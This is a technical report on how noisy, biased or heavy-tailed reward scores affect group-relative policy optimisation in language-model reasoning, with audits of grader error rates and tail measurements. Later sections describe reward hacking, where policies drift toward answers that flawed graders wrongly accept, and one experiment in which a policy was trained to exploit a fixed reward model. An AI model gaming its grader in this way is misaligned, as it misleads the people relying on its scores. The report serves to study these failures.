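# How noisy and heavy-tailed reward scores destabilise group-relative policy optimisation in language-model reasoning

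## How group-relative training turns scores into updates

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm for training large language models, mostly on problems in mathematics and programming. The model answers each problem several times, and a program or a second model scores this group of answers. Training then raises the probability of answers that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, introduced the algorithm. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) applied it to a general reasoning model, and Wolfe, in *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, describes it as the most common choice for training open reasoning models.

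Reward scores are imperfect. A checker may reject "1/2" because its answer key has "0.5", and a neural scorer may return a number far outside its usual range. The effect of such errors on training depends on how the algorithm converts scores into changes in the model's weights.

### One training step

The *policy* is the language model in training. For each prompt it samples a *group* of G answers. A *grader*, meaning anything that scores answers during training, gives answer i a score r_i. GRPO converts the score into an *advantage*, the signed weight that the answer carries in the update:

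$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{\sigma}$$

where m is the mean of the group's G scores and σ is their standard deviation.

Suppose the eight answers in a group score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Their mean is 0.5. The average squared distance from the mean is 0.075, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.274.

| Score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
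| Score minus mean | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Advantage | +1.46 | +1.10 | +0.73 | +0.37 | −0.37 | −0.73 | −1.10 | −1.46 |

This calculation divides the sum of squared deviations by G, as does *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026). PyTorch's standard deviation function divides by G − 1 by default, which would give a standard deviation of 0.293 and a top advantage of 1.37.

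Only an answer's standing within its group survives the conversion. Adding 100 to all eight scores changes nothing, and neither does multiplying them by ten. Scores squeezed between 0.501 and 0.509 in the same pattern would produce exactly the same advantages as the scores in the table. The advantages always sum to zero and their squares always sum to G, so a group has a fixed amount of weight to share out, however close or far apart its scores lie. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which disturbs this only when the scores are almost equal.)

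Every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage. GRPO then maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(w_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(w_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\;-\;\beta\,\text{KL}$$

averaged over prompts. Here |o_i| is the length of answer i in tokens, and w_{i,t} is the probability of token t under the current policy divided by its probability under the slightly older policy that sampled the answer. The KL term penalises drift away from a fixed reference model. Some later recipes leave it out.

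*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced clipping as part of PPO, GRPO's predecessor. Clipping removes the incentive for a large change. With ε at 0.2, raising the probability of a token in the example's best answer stops improving the objective once the token is 20 per cent more likely than it was at sampling time.

Clipping bounds the probability ratio but not the advantage, so a distorted advantage can still affect the update at full size. At the first gradient step on freshly sampled answers, every ratio equals 1, so clipping has no effect and each answer's contribution to the gradient scales with its advantage. *DeepSeekMath* took only one gradient step per batch of samples, so clipping never had an effect in that setup. Even with more steps, clipping works in only one direction for each answer. When the advantage is negative, it limits the incentive to lower the answer's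 probability, but it does not shrink the answer's term in the objective if the ratio has risen above 1 + ε.

### Why the group replaced a value network

PPO trains a second network alongside the policy, called the value network or critic, to predict from a partial answer how well the finished answer will score. The advantage measures how far the outcome exceeds that prediction, so PPO doesn't need a group of answers for comparison.

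*DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for dropping the critic. The first is that the critic is usually about as large as the policy, so training it takes a lot of memory and compute. Wolfe estimates that training takes roughly 16 gigabytes of memory per billion parameters at half precision, compared with about 2 gigabytes for running a model, so a seven-billion-parameter critic would take over 100 gigabytes. The second is that the grader usually scores only the end of an answer, which makes it hard to train a critic to predict accurately at every token. Group-relative training replaces the critic's prediction with the group's mean score, which it subtracts from each answer's score.

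Without a critic to carry over what it has learned from earlier prompts and batches, GRPO must estimate both the expected score and the spread from the answers the policy has just sampled. For eight scores spread like those in the table, the standard error of the mean is about 0.1, a quarter of the distance between the best answer and the mean. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, which would cut that error to under 0.04, but groups that large take a lot of compute, and many later runs use 16 or fewer. Li and colleagues note that methods without a critic "still depend on small-sample statistics".

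*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) works through the smallest case, a group of two answers. Dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference between their scores, so the higher-scoring answer gets +1 and the other gets −1, whether the scores were 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.51 and 0.49. If the small gap is grading error, it still gets as much weight in the update as a real difference.

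The *normalisation pool* is the set of scores used to compute the mean and standard deviation, and it need not be a single group. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version in which a model scores each reasoning step. The pool then contains the scores for every step of all G answers, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from the steps that end at or after it. Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, the usual pool is an entire batch. A larger pool gives steadier statistics, but an extreme score in it affects more answers.

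### Dr. GRPO, DAPO and GSPO

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objects to dividing by the standard deviation. When a grader gives only 0 or 1, the standard deviation is smallest for questions that the policy nearly always or almost never gets right, so dividing by it gives those questions extra weight. The paper proposes Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which still subtracts the group mean from each score but removes the divisions by the standard deviation and by answer length.

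*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows how to compute the size of this effect. If k of G answers are right, the standard deviation σ is √(k(G−k))/G. The GRPO update for that question equals σ times the difference between the average gradient that makes the right answers more likely and the average gradient that makes the wrong answers more likely. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its factor is σ² instead. In a group of eight, a question with one right answer has σ = 0.33 and an evenly split question has σ = 0.5. If the gradient difference is the same size for both questions, GRPO gives the harder question about 66 per cent of the weight of the even one, and Dr. GRPO gives it 44 per cent.

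There is a case for keeping the division by the standard deviation. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) shows, for a simplified class of policies and questions with a single right answer, that this division acts as a step size that adapts to each question. It also keeps the scale of the scores from affecting GRPO's advantages. Dr. GRPO omits the division, so multiplying the scores by 100 multiplies its advantages by 100. This hardly matters with 0/1 scores, but it matters a good deal when the grader's scores have no fixed range.

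*DAPO* (2025) keeps dividing by the group's standard deviation. It discards every group whose answers are all right or all wrong, because every advantage in such a group is zero, and samples more prompts until the batch is full. It also raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, so that the probabilities of unlikely tokens can increase more.

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSPO, which keeps GRPO's advantage formula but replaces the separate likelihood ratio for each token with one ratio per answer, the geometric mean of its token ratios. Zheng and colleagues attribute GRPO's training collapses to the token ratios, not to the scores. They argue that each token ratio rests on a single sampled token and so adds noise that builds up over long answers. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through a few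 of many subnetworks. In one 48-layer model, about 10 per cent of the subnetworks active for the same answer changed after each gradient update, which made the token ratios fluctuate.

### Where the scores come from

Most reasoning training uses a *verifier*, a grader that returns right or wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, sorts verifiers by how they work. Answer checkers extract the final answer and compare it with a reference, using string rules or symbolic algebra. Execution-based checkers run a program against tests, or pass a formal proof to a proof checker. Model-based verifiers are language models that judge an answer against a reference. Each kind makes different mistakes, and audits have measured how often.

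A *reward model*, by contrast, is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a real number with no natural upper or lower limit. GRPO works with either kind of grader, and *DeepSeekMath* used a reward model.

Many reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, each pair with a label for the better one. The usual training loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of preference:

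$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

The predictions depend only on the difference r_a − r_b, so adding 50 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves them unchanged. The zero point is therefore arbitrary and can differ from one prompt to the next. The scale also has little meaning. A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73 per cent chance that the higher-scored answer is labelled as preferred, but it doesn't measure how correct either answer is. When the labels agree, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the spread of scores depends on how long training lasted and what limited the gap's growth. The loss also barely constrains large gaps. A gap of 5 already corresponds to 99.3 per cent, and widening it to 10 changes the loss on that pair by less than 0.01.

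GRPO suits reward models partly because it compares answers within a group. *DeepSeekMath* points out that this matches how such models are trained, and subtracting the group mean removes the arbitrary zero from their scores. But the Bradley–Terry loss sets no upper limit on a score, and an answer unlike anything in the training pairs can score far from the rest of its group.

### Noise, bias, heavy tails and outliers

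Papers on unreliable rewards tend to run four properties together, and they have different consequences.

*Random noise* is error that follows no pattern the policy could learn. Gupta and Joshi call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is truly correct, and not on the question or anything else about the answer. Such errors average out over enough samples, but only slightly in a group of eight.

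*Bias* is error that consistently favours one direction, so averaging does not remove it. If the bias depends on a feature of the answer, such as length or a stock opening phrase, the policy may learn to produce or avoid that feature. For example, the training setup in *DAPO* initially penalised any answer that ran past the length limit, even if its reasoning was sound. Leaving those answers out of the update raised accuracy on a competition-mathematics test from 30 to 36 per cent.

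A distribution of scores has a *heavy tail* if the probability of extreme values falls off more slowly than any exponential. Under a normal distribution, a value more than five standard deviations from the mean occurs about once in 1.7 million draws. Under Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed example, it occurs about once in 300. *DAPO* scored 8,192 answers per sampling round. At that rate, a grader whose scores followed this t-distribution would produce more than two dozen such values per round, while a grader with normally distributed scores would produce one roughly every 200 rounds.

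In *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove their heavy-tail results without assuming a finite variance. Evidence of heavy tails does not show that the variance is infinite, however, because a log-normal distribution has a heavy tail and a finite variance.

An *outlier* is a score far from the rest of its normalisation pool, whatever the cause. A software fault that returns −100 among scores between 0 and 1 creates an outlier even when the score distribution is not heavy-tailed. A reward model with heavy-tailed scores will still produce many groups of eight that contain no outliers.

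A 0/1 verifier can be noisy and biased, but it cannot have heavy tails. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, model its errors as random flips. Let p be the true share of right answers, ρ⁺ the false-positive rate (wrong answers accepted) and ρ⁻ the false-negative rate (right answers rejected). The average score is then

$$\mu = \rho^{+} + (1-\rho^{+}-\rho^{-})\,p$$

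and the variance is μ(1 − μ), which never exceeds one quarter. With 10 per cent false positives, 20 per cent false negatives and half the answers right, the average score is 0.45 instead of 0.5. Subtracting the group mean takes out the constant ρ⁺. What remains is the factor J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, here 0.7, by which the errors shrink the average difference in score between right and wrong answers.

Even when a verifier's scores are bounded, one answer can be an outlier in its group. If only one of eight answers passes, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. If the verifier passed it by mistake, a wrong answer has the largest weight in the group.

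### The hypothesis

This report examines the claim that extreme scores distort the mean and standard deviation of the normalisation pool, which distorts the advantages and destabilises training. Li and colleagues make a version of this claim in their multi-agent paper. They state that reasoning rewards can be noisy, biased and heavy-tailed, and that a few anomalous samples skew the batch statistics, causing updates to oscillate or training to diverge.

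The first two links can be checked by simple arithmetic on eight numbers. The third, from a bad advantage to a failed run, is harder to check because the outcome also depends on averaging over many prompts, clipping at later gradient steps, and whether the policy can learn to repeat whatever earned the odd score. A collapsed GRPO run doesn't by itself show that bad scores caused the collapse, because the unstable token ratios that Zheng and colleagues describe could also cause a run to fail when every score was correct.

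## Audits of the errors graders make

An audit runs a grader on a fixed set of answers that a more trusted source has already labelled right or wrong, and counts the disagreements. No model is trained, so the result reflects only the grader. The two basic measures are the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts) and the false-negative rate (the share of right answers it rejects).

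Many papers report precision and recall instead of false-positive and false-negative rates. Recall is the share of right answers that the grader accepts, or one minus the false-negative rate. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and it depends on the proportion of right answers in the sample as well as on the grader. A precision of 0.99 with a recall of 0.90 implies a false-positive rate of 0.9 per cent if half the answers are right, but 3.6 per cent if four fifths are.

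Gupta and Joshi survey many of these audits. They looked for work published up to September 2026 that trains or evaluates a language model with an automatically computed reward and examines the errors in that reward. They found 58 studies through keyword searches and the reference lists of four seed papers. For each study, they recorded the type of grader, the origin and direction of its errors, and any effect on training. They excluded reward models trained on human preferences unless the work helped explain verifier errors, so the survey covers verifiers much better than graders with unbounded scores. The studies also differ too much in models and labels to pool their error rates, so they compare the direction of effects instead of their size.

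### Rule-based checkers reject right answers

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three open-source answer checkers on four sets of mathematics problems. GPT-4o labelled each answer by comparing it with the reference answer. On a sample of 1,000, its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

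On answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, all three checkers had a precision of about 0.99 or higher on every problem set. Their average recall was 0.86, 0.92 and 0.93. On general-science questions, precision stayed at 0.98 or above, but recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58, so the checker with the lowest recall rejected almost two-thirds of the correct answers.

The checker with the lowest recall mostly matches strings. The other two can parse mathematical notation, but they miss equivalences that depend on context. One question asked for an angle, and a checker rejected "45°" because the reference was π/4. In another case, the reference was the binomial coefficient C(n, 4), and the model had written it as n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24.

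Checkers also reject correct answers over trivial differences in format. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning, such as adding a full stop. Any rejection was therefore an error, so the audit needed no human labels. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of the rewrites. Two of the four were settings of the same library, Math-Verify, and they disagreed on 49.9 per cent of cases. With the library's default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0 per cent of the failures on formats it is supposed to handle.

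These percentages don't estimate recall during training, because models don't produce such rewrites at equal rates. Math-Verify's default setting accepted 79.9 per cent of Xin's rewrites, while Huang and colleagues measured an average recall of 0.93 for the same library on real model answers.

Xin also found false positives that follow an exact rule. One checker allows a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or larger, and none when the reference was smaller. This threshold can't be seen from the overall rate of 16.0 per cent. A model of random flips would miss it too, because it would spread the same errors evenly over all questions.

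The most widely quoted figure on false negatives in mathematical training comes from *TinyV* (2025). Gupta and Joshi report that 38.5 per cent of 226,000 answers rejected by a rule-based checker were right, and that these were rejected mostly because of differences in language, formatting or notation. Later papers, including Xin's, cite this as a false-negative rate, but it is the share of *rejected* answers that were right. If a checker with no false positives accepts 60 per cent of all answers, and 38.5 per cent of the remainder are right, then about 75 per cent of all answers are right and the false-negative rate is about 20 per cent.

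Some grading errors come from the reference answer. Zhu and Kang, cited by Gupta and Joshi, wanted deliberately bad labels, so they collected answers that a checker had marked wrong. They found that 16.4 per cent were correct, because some references were incomplete and some equivalence checks had failed. A wrong reference can also produce false positives, since even a perfect comparison will accept a wrong answer that matches it. Gupta and Joshi report that 11 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a widely used programming benchmark, have wrong reference solutions.

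### Model judges and test suites accept wrong answers

A rule-based checker rejects any answer it cannot match, so its errors tend to be rejections of correct answers. A language model acting as judge has no such default, and it can accept a fluent wrong answer because it looks much like a right one. Some judges also accept answers with no content.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a rule-based checker with a language-model verifier on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems. Gupta and Joshi give the rates as no false positives and 10.4 per cent false negatives for the rule-based checker, and 33.6 and 16.2 per cent for the language model. The language model therefore had higher rates of both kinds of error on this benchmark, even though people usually choose one for its flexibility about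 format.

El Mansouri and colleagues estimated error rates for three reward models. They used a threshold to turn each model's real-valued scores into accept or reject verdicts, and created wrong answers by changing numbers in correct ones or adding bugs to working code. The table lists their estimates beside the MATH-500 figures, and its last column gives J, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates.

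| Grader | Task | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model verifier | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | GSM8K | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | APPS (programming) | 53.0% | 23.3% | 0.24 |

AceMath-7B-RM is the clearest exception to the models' general leniency. It accepted almost no wrong answers but rejected two in five correct ones. The threshold may explain part of this, since raising the cut-off on any real-valued score reduces false positives and increases false negatives. GRPO can use the raw scores without a cut-off, and these two error rates are a poor guide to how far apart those scores are. Testing on altered answers also makes the estimates less reliable, because a policy's own mistakes may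 be harder to spot than a changed number.

Huang and colleagues found another exception when they gave small language models the reference answer and the policy's final answer, but not its reasoning. Precision was at least 0.94 on all four mathematics sets, partly because of easy cases. On the answers that Math-Verify had not accepted, the same untrained judges' average precision ranged from 0.66 to 0.84. Still, judging whether two expressions are equal is a narrower task than judging a whole solution, and a persuasive argument is less likely to mislead the judge.

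Test suites for code also tend to err by accepting, because a program passes unless a test fails, so bugs that the tests do not exercise go unnoticed. Gupta and Joshi describe work by Liu and colleagues, who enlarged HumanEval's test suite 80-fold and found that measured pass rates fell by up to 19.3 to 28.9 per cent. They also cite Rajan, whose automated search looked for patches that were known to be wrong but passed the tests. It found one for 28.5 per cent of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. That figure is the share of tasks for which a search can find such a patch, and the share of ordinary wrong patches that pass could be much lower.

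Stricter tests can reject correct programs. When language models wrote additional tests to close the gaps Rajan had found, 61.9 per cent of those tests were defective and rejected the benchmark's own reference patch. Zhang, whom Gupta and Joshi also cite, inspected programs that passed an original test suite but failed an extended one, and found that only about half were wrong. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a grader tends to accept wrong answers or reject right ones depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether it is a rule, a test suite or a model.

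### Errors cluster within a group

An average error rate doesn't show how errors are distributed across groups, which matters because GRPO compares answers only within a group. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are right and the false-negative rate is 10.4 per cent. If the errors are independent, the checker will reject all eight about once in 70 million such groups. If all eight answers share a format that the checker cannot read, it will reject them all.

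Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this clustering in 24,998 groups of eight answers from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The measure is the intraclass correlation, which is 0 when errors are no more alike within a group than between groups and 1 when every group is uniform. The estimate was 0.530, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.500 to 0.560. The standard formula for clustered samples converts it into an effective group size:

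$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{8}{1 + 7 \times 0.530} = 1.70$$

Averaging over eight answers then reduces grading error only as much as averaging over 1.7 independent ones would.

The correlation varied with the form of the answer. It was close to zero for answers with units written as text, 0.09 for answers with trailing whitespace, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. The whitespace problems that dominated Xin's earlier audit therefore cluster less strongly than problems with fractions or square roots.

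Shared format is only one possible cause of the correlation. If a checker errs often on some problems and rarely on others, pooling them produces a positive correlation even when the errors within each problem are independent. Xin acknowledges this but does not separate the two effects. The calculation also used the checkers' verdicts and the reference answers, not the human labels that Xin collected for another part of the study. A mismatch with the reference can be a grading error or a wrong answer, so some of the correlation may reflect a weak model failing the same hard problem eight times.

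When a grader wrongly rejects all eight answers in a GRPO group, the group provides no learning signal, though it does not push the policy in a wrong direction. Xin recalculated the advantages under four rule-based configurations and found that any two of them gave different signs for at least one advantage in no more than 0.83 per cent of groups. This comparison misses any error that all four configurations share.

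Adding more graders may not help much. Gupta and Joshi cite Kohli's finding that a panel of nine model judges carried about as much information as two independent votes, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

### Error rates change as the policy improves

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and then judge one another's solutions without a reference answer. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 32 per cent of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, and 83 per cent of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B (these are its false-positive rates). The comparison covered only problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong answer, so easier problems cannot account for the difference.

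Weak models often contradicted themselves or made errors visible on the surface, while strong models tended to make one early error, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. A second model that checked the solutions for surface errors found fewer as the solvers became more capable.

False negatives depended more on the difficulty of the problem. The judges often solved the problem themselves and compared their solution with the one they were judging, and on hard problems their own solution was more often wrong. Gupta and Joshi report from this study that the judges marked 49.0 per cent of right answers wrong in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 per cent in the easiest.

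Rule-based checkers get worse as the models they grade get stronger. Huang and colleagues found that average recall fell to 0.92 for answers from long-reasoning models, well below the figure for weaker models. They attribute the drop to complex problems that only the stronger models can solve and whose answers the rules misjudge.

The share of rewards that go to wrong answers can fall even as a judge's false-positive rate rises, because a better policy gives fewer wrong answers. If half of a policy's answers are right, a judge that accepts every right answer and 32 per cent of the wrong ones gives about 24 per cent of its rewards to wrong answers. If 90 per cent are right and the judge accepts 83 per cent of the wrong ones, the share is about 8 per cent. But the rewards then distinguish right from wrong answers less well within a mixed group, because most wrong answers get the same score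 as the right ones.

Both studies compared different models at one point in time, and a single policy may not change during training in the way that Llama-3.1-8B differs from Qwen3-32B. Gupta and Joshi treat drift in reference-based graders as a hypothesis, but they cite one direct observation in which a model that scored individual reasoning steps lost accuracy as training went on.

### What a fixed set of answers leaves out

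GRPO makes accepted answers more likely, including those accepted by mistake, so during training the policy moves away from the audited answers and towards whatever the grader rewards. Suppose a grader always accepts one kind of wrong answer, which makes up one in 10,000 of the policy's answers at the start. An audit of 2,000 answers has an 82 per cent chance of containing no such answers. A training run that samples 8,192 answers per round, as *DAPO* did, will probably produce at least one in its first round.

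Graders need to be audited even when the training run is monitored. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that the information available during training is in general not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers. The score can rise because the policy is solving more problems or because the grader is accepting more wrong answers, and separate labels of correctness are needed to tell which. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, and testing model-based graders with adversarial inputs.

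Some evidence suggests that an audit can predict how training will go if it measures how a grader ranks answers. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses decision tasks whose rules exist as program code, so an exact checker can assess the reasons for a decision as well as the decision itself. A grader that checked only the decision did no better than chance at picking the faithful explanation over an unfaithful one, with an error rate of 0.504. A four-billion-parameter policy then trained against several flawed graders while the exact checker also scored every answer. The direction of a grader's errors and its rate of wrong selections, both measured beforehand, predicted which of four outcomes each run would have. Most reasoning tasks have no exact checker for the steps of an argument, so an audit would need human or model labels to make the same measurements.

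## Measurements of how heavy the score tails are

Audits measure how often a grader's verdict is wrong. The hypothesis that extreme scores destabilise training depends instead on how far a score can lie from the others and how often that happens. This question applies to reward models and other graders with real-valued scores, not to verifiers that return only 0 or 1.

### Definition

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call the distribution of a score X heavy-tailed if

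$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0.$$

A distribution's tail is heavier than any exponential if its tail probability multiplied by e^{tx} grows without bound as x increases, for every t > 0. Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom meets this condition because its tail probability shrinks roughly like 1/x³, which is slower than any exponential decay. An exponential distribution with tail e^{−x} does not, because at t = ½ the product is e^{x/2}e^{−x} = e^{−x/2}, which goes to zero.

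This definition covers only high scores. In GRPO, a very low score also shifts the group's mean and standard deviation, so the lower tail needs to be measured separately.

A score with an upper limit cannot be heavy-tailed in this sense, since P(X > x) is zero beyond the limit. Strictly speaking, this rules out every reward model, because a model with a finite context window has a finite number of possible inputs and therefore a highest score, as Kwa and colleagues point out. They instead call a score distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. A sample can test that fit only up to the largest score it contains.

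*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how heavy tails are with a parameter θ. The probability of a score larger than t in size is at most 2exp(−(t/K)^θ) for some scale K. A normal distribution has θ = 2, an exponential has θ = 1, and values below 1 allow heavy tails. The largest of n independent scores then grows at most like (log n)^{1/θ}. Going from 8 scores to 8,192 multiplies log n by 4.3, so at that rate the largest score roughly doubles when θ is 2 and grows about 19-fold when θ is ½. Tail weight therefore matters much more when scores are normalised over a whole batch than over a group of eight.

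### Reading the tail from a sample

A *normal probability plot* sorts the scores and plots each one against the value expected at that rank from a normal distribution. Normally distributed scores fall on a straight line. If the right end bends upwards, the highest scores are larger than a normal distribution would produce. A tail can be heavier than normal and still be light, so Kwa and colleagues also plot scores against an exponential distribution, which marks the boundary between light and heavy tails. On that plot, a light tail looks straight or bends downwards, and a heavy tail gets steeper without limit.

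The *Hill estimator* uses only the k highest scores. It averages the logarithms of their ratios to the next score down:

$$\hat{\xi}_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{x_{(i)}}{x_{(k+1)}}$$

where x₍₁₎ is the highest score, x₍₂₎ the second highest, and so on. If the tail follows a power law, with P(X > x) shrinking like x^{−a}, the estimate settles near 1/a. For the t-distribution with three degrees of freedom that is one third. Analysts plot the estimate for many values of k and look for a stretch where it is stable. The method can miss heavy tails that do not follow a power law, such as the log-normal.

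The Hill estimator also suits reward models badly because the zero point of their scores is arbitrary. Suppose the three highest scores are 8, 4 and 2. With k = 2, the Hill estimate is 1.04, but adding 50 to every score lowers it to 0.07. A probability plot avoids this problem because adding a constant shifts the line without changing its shape.

Some papers plot the *moment generating function*, the average of e^{tX} over scores X, for a range of values of t. If the distribution has a heavy right tail, this function is infinite at every positive t. But the average over a finite sample is always finite, and at larger t it mostly reflects the single highest score. A wide spread alone can also make the function grow quickly. For a normal distribution with mean zero, its value at t = 1 is 1.6 if the standard deviation is 1, and 90 if the standard deviation is 3.

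### The claim about reasoning rewards

In their multi-agent paper, Li and colleagues describe reasoning rewards as noisy, biased and heavy-tailed, and support this with one figure. They had a language model answer random questions from two sets of mathematics problems, MATH500 and Gaokao2023, and scored the answers with a reward model. The figure shows the distribution of scores for each set along with its moment generating function. In the caption, they conclude only that the distribution is "biased".

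The paper reports no tail test on these scores, whether a Hill estimate, a probability plot or a fitted distribution. It also doesn't name the reward model or give the number of answers the model scored. The only heavy-tailed data in the appendix are synthetic: simulated samples from known distributions, used to test the estimator, and the settings for noise added during training. These show how a method copes with heavy tails, but not whether real scores have them.

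A plot of scores alone cannot show that they are biased, because detecting bias requires knowing which answers were right. Even a perfectly accurate grader can produce a lopsided distribution. If 80 per cent of the answers are right and score near 10, while the rest score near 0, the distribution has a long left side without any grading error.

Li and colleagues also expect interaction between agents to make the problem worse. In their setup, an agent's total reward is the score of its own revised answer plus a multiple of the improvement in its partner's answer, so it combines three scores. If the three were independent and equally spread, and the multiple were 1, the total would have a standard deviation 1.7 times that of a single score. Interaction could therefore make rewards more variable, but adding and subtracting light-tailed scores cannot produce a heavy tail, which would still have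 to come from the grader.

### Scores before optimisation

Kwa and colleagues ran tail tests on two general-purpose reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia, a family of open language models. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts that Llama 7B-chat had generated.

| Reward model | Text | Result |
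|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | Random tokens | Approximately normal |
| Starling 7B-alpha | Generated by Llama 7B-chat | Approximately normal, with a left skew; the Hill estimate never stabilises |
| Starling 7B-alpha | Random tokens | Ambiguous; heavier than normal, with an outlier on the exponential plot |

In the ambiguous case, the Hill estimate was about 0.20 at the upper end and fluctuated elsewhere. If accurate, 0.20 would mean a power law with exponent 5, which is heavy-tailed but has a finite variance. Kwa and colleagues consider the estimate compatible with a light tail. They also reasonably give this case less weight because a trained policy does not write random tokens.

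The result for generated text is the most relevant to training, but each text began with five random tokens instead of a real question, and none involved mathematical reasoning. The sample is also small compared with a training run. At 8,192 answers per round, as in *DAPO*, a run scores about 16,000 answers in two rounds and more than eight million in a thousand. A type of answer that gets an extreme score but appears only once in 100,000 samples would probably be missing from Kwa and colleagues' data, yet it would appear about 80 times in a thousand-round run.

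In later work, Zhang and colleagues write that common open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on prompts like those they were trained on. They plotted the scores of their own small reward model, trained on dialogue preferences, and judged by eye that the distribution was close to light-tailed. They had to transform the scores to study heavy tails. Their introduction nevertheless lists reward-model scores as one place where heavy tails arise, and cites Kwa and colleagues, who mostly found light tails. Two of the paper's authors, Huiming Zhang and Wan Tian, also co-wrote the multi-agent paper that calls reasoning rewards heavy-tailed.

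Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, seem to contradict this. They study how to choose among many answers from a fixed model. They computed a separate Hill estimate for each of 500 chat prompts, using 1,024 answers per prompt, and the estimated tails ranged from light to heavy.

Hsu and colleagues use "heavy" in a different sense, though. They first scale the scores to lie between 0 and 1, so no tail can be heavy in the strict sense. They then model the probability that a score is within u of the maximum as u^{1/κ}, and call the tail heavy when κ is large. With κ = 10, about 63 per cent of answers score within 0.01 of the maximum, and with κ = 0.1 practically none do. A heavy-tailed prompt in this sense has many answers near the maximum, so no single high score stands out. Any outlier in a group of eight answers to such a prompt will usually be a low score. The finding that prompts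 differ a great deal is still useful, because pooling scores over prompts hides these differences.

Hsu and colleagues also warn that the Hill estimator is noisy with fewer than 50 samples. Many GRPO runs sample 16 or fewer answers per prompt, so one group is too small to estimate the tail reliably.

These measurements cover random tokens, dialogue and chat prompts. None of them tests the score tails of a reward model trained for mathematics, or of a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution. The claim about reasoning rewards most directly concerns these two kinds of model.

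### Tails that training produces

All the light-tailed results describe answers that no one had optimised against the grader, but training changes which answers the grader scores. In the clearest example, Zhang and colleagues used GRPO, with eight answers per prompt, to train a policy to exploit weaknesses in a fixed reward model. With the usual KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores grew heavier, and the moment generating function grew faster than that of a standard normal distribution. As the policy moved further from its starting point, its scores from the fixed model kept rising, while its scores from a second reward model not used in training rose at first and then fell. A different penalty, which more heavily penalises making individual answers much more likely, reduced the growth of the tail.

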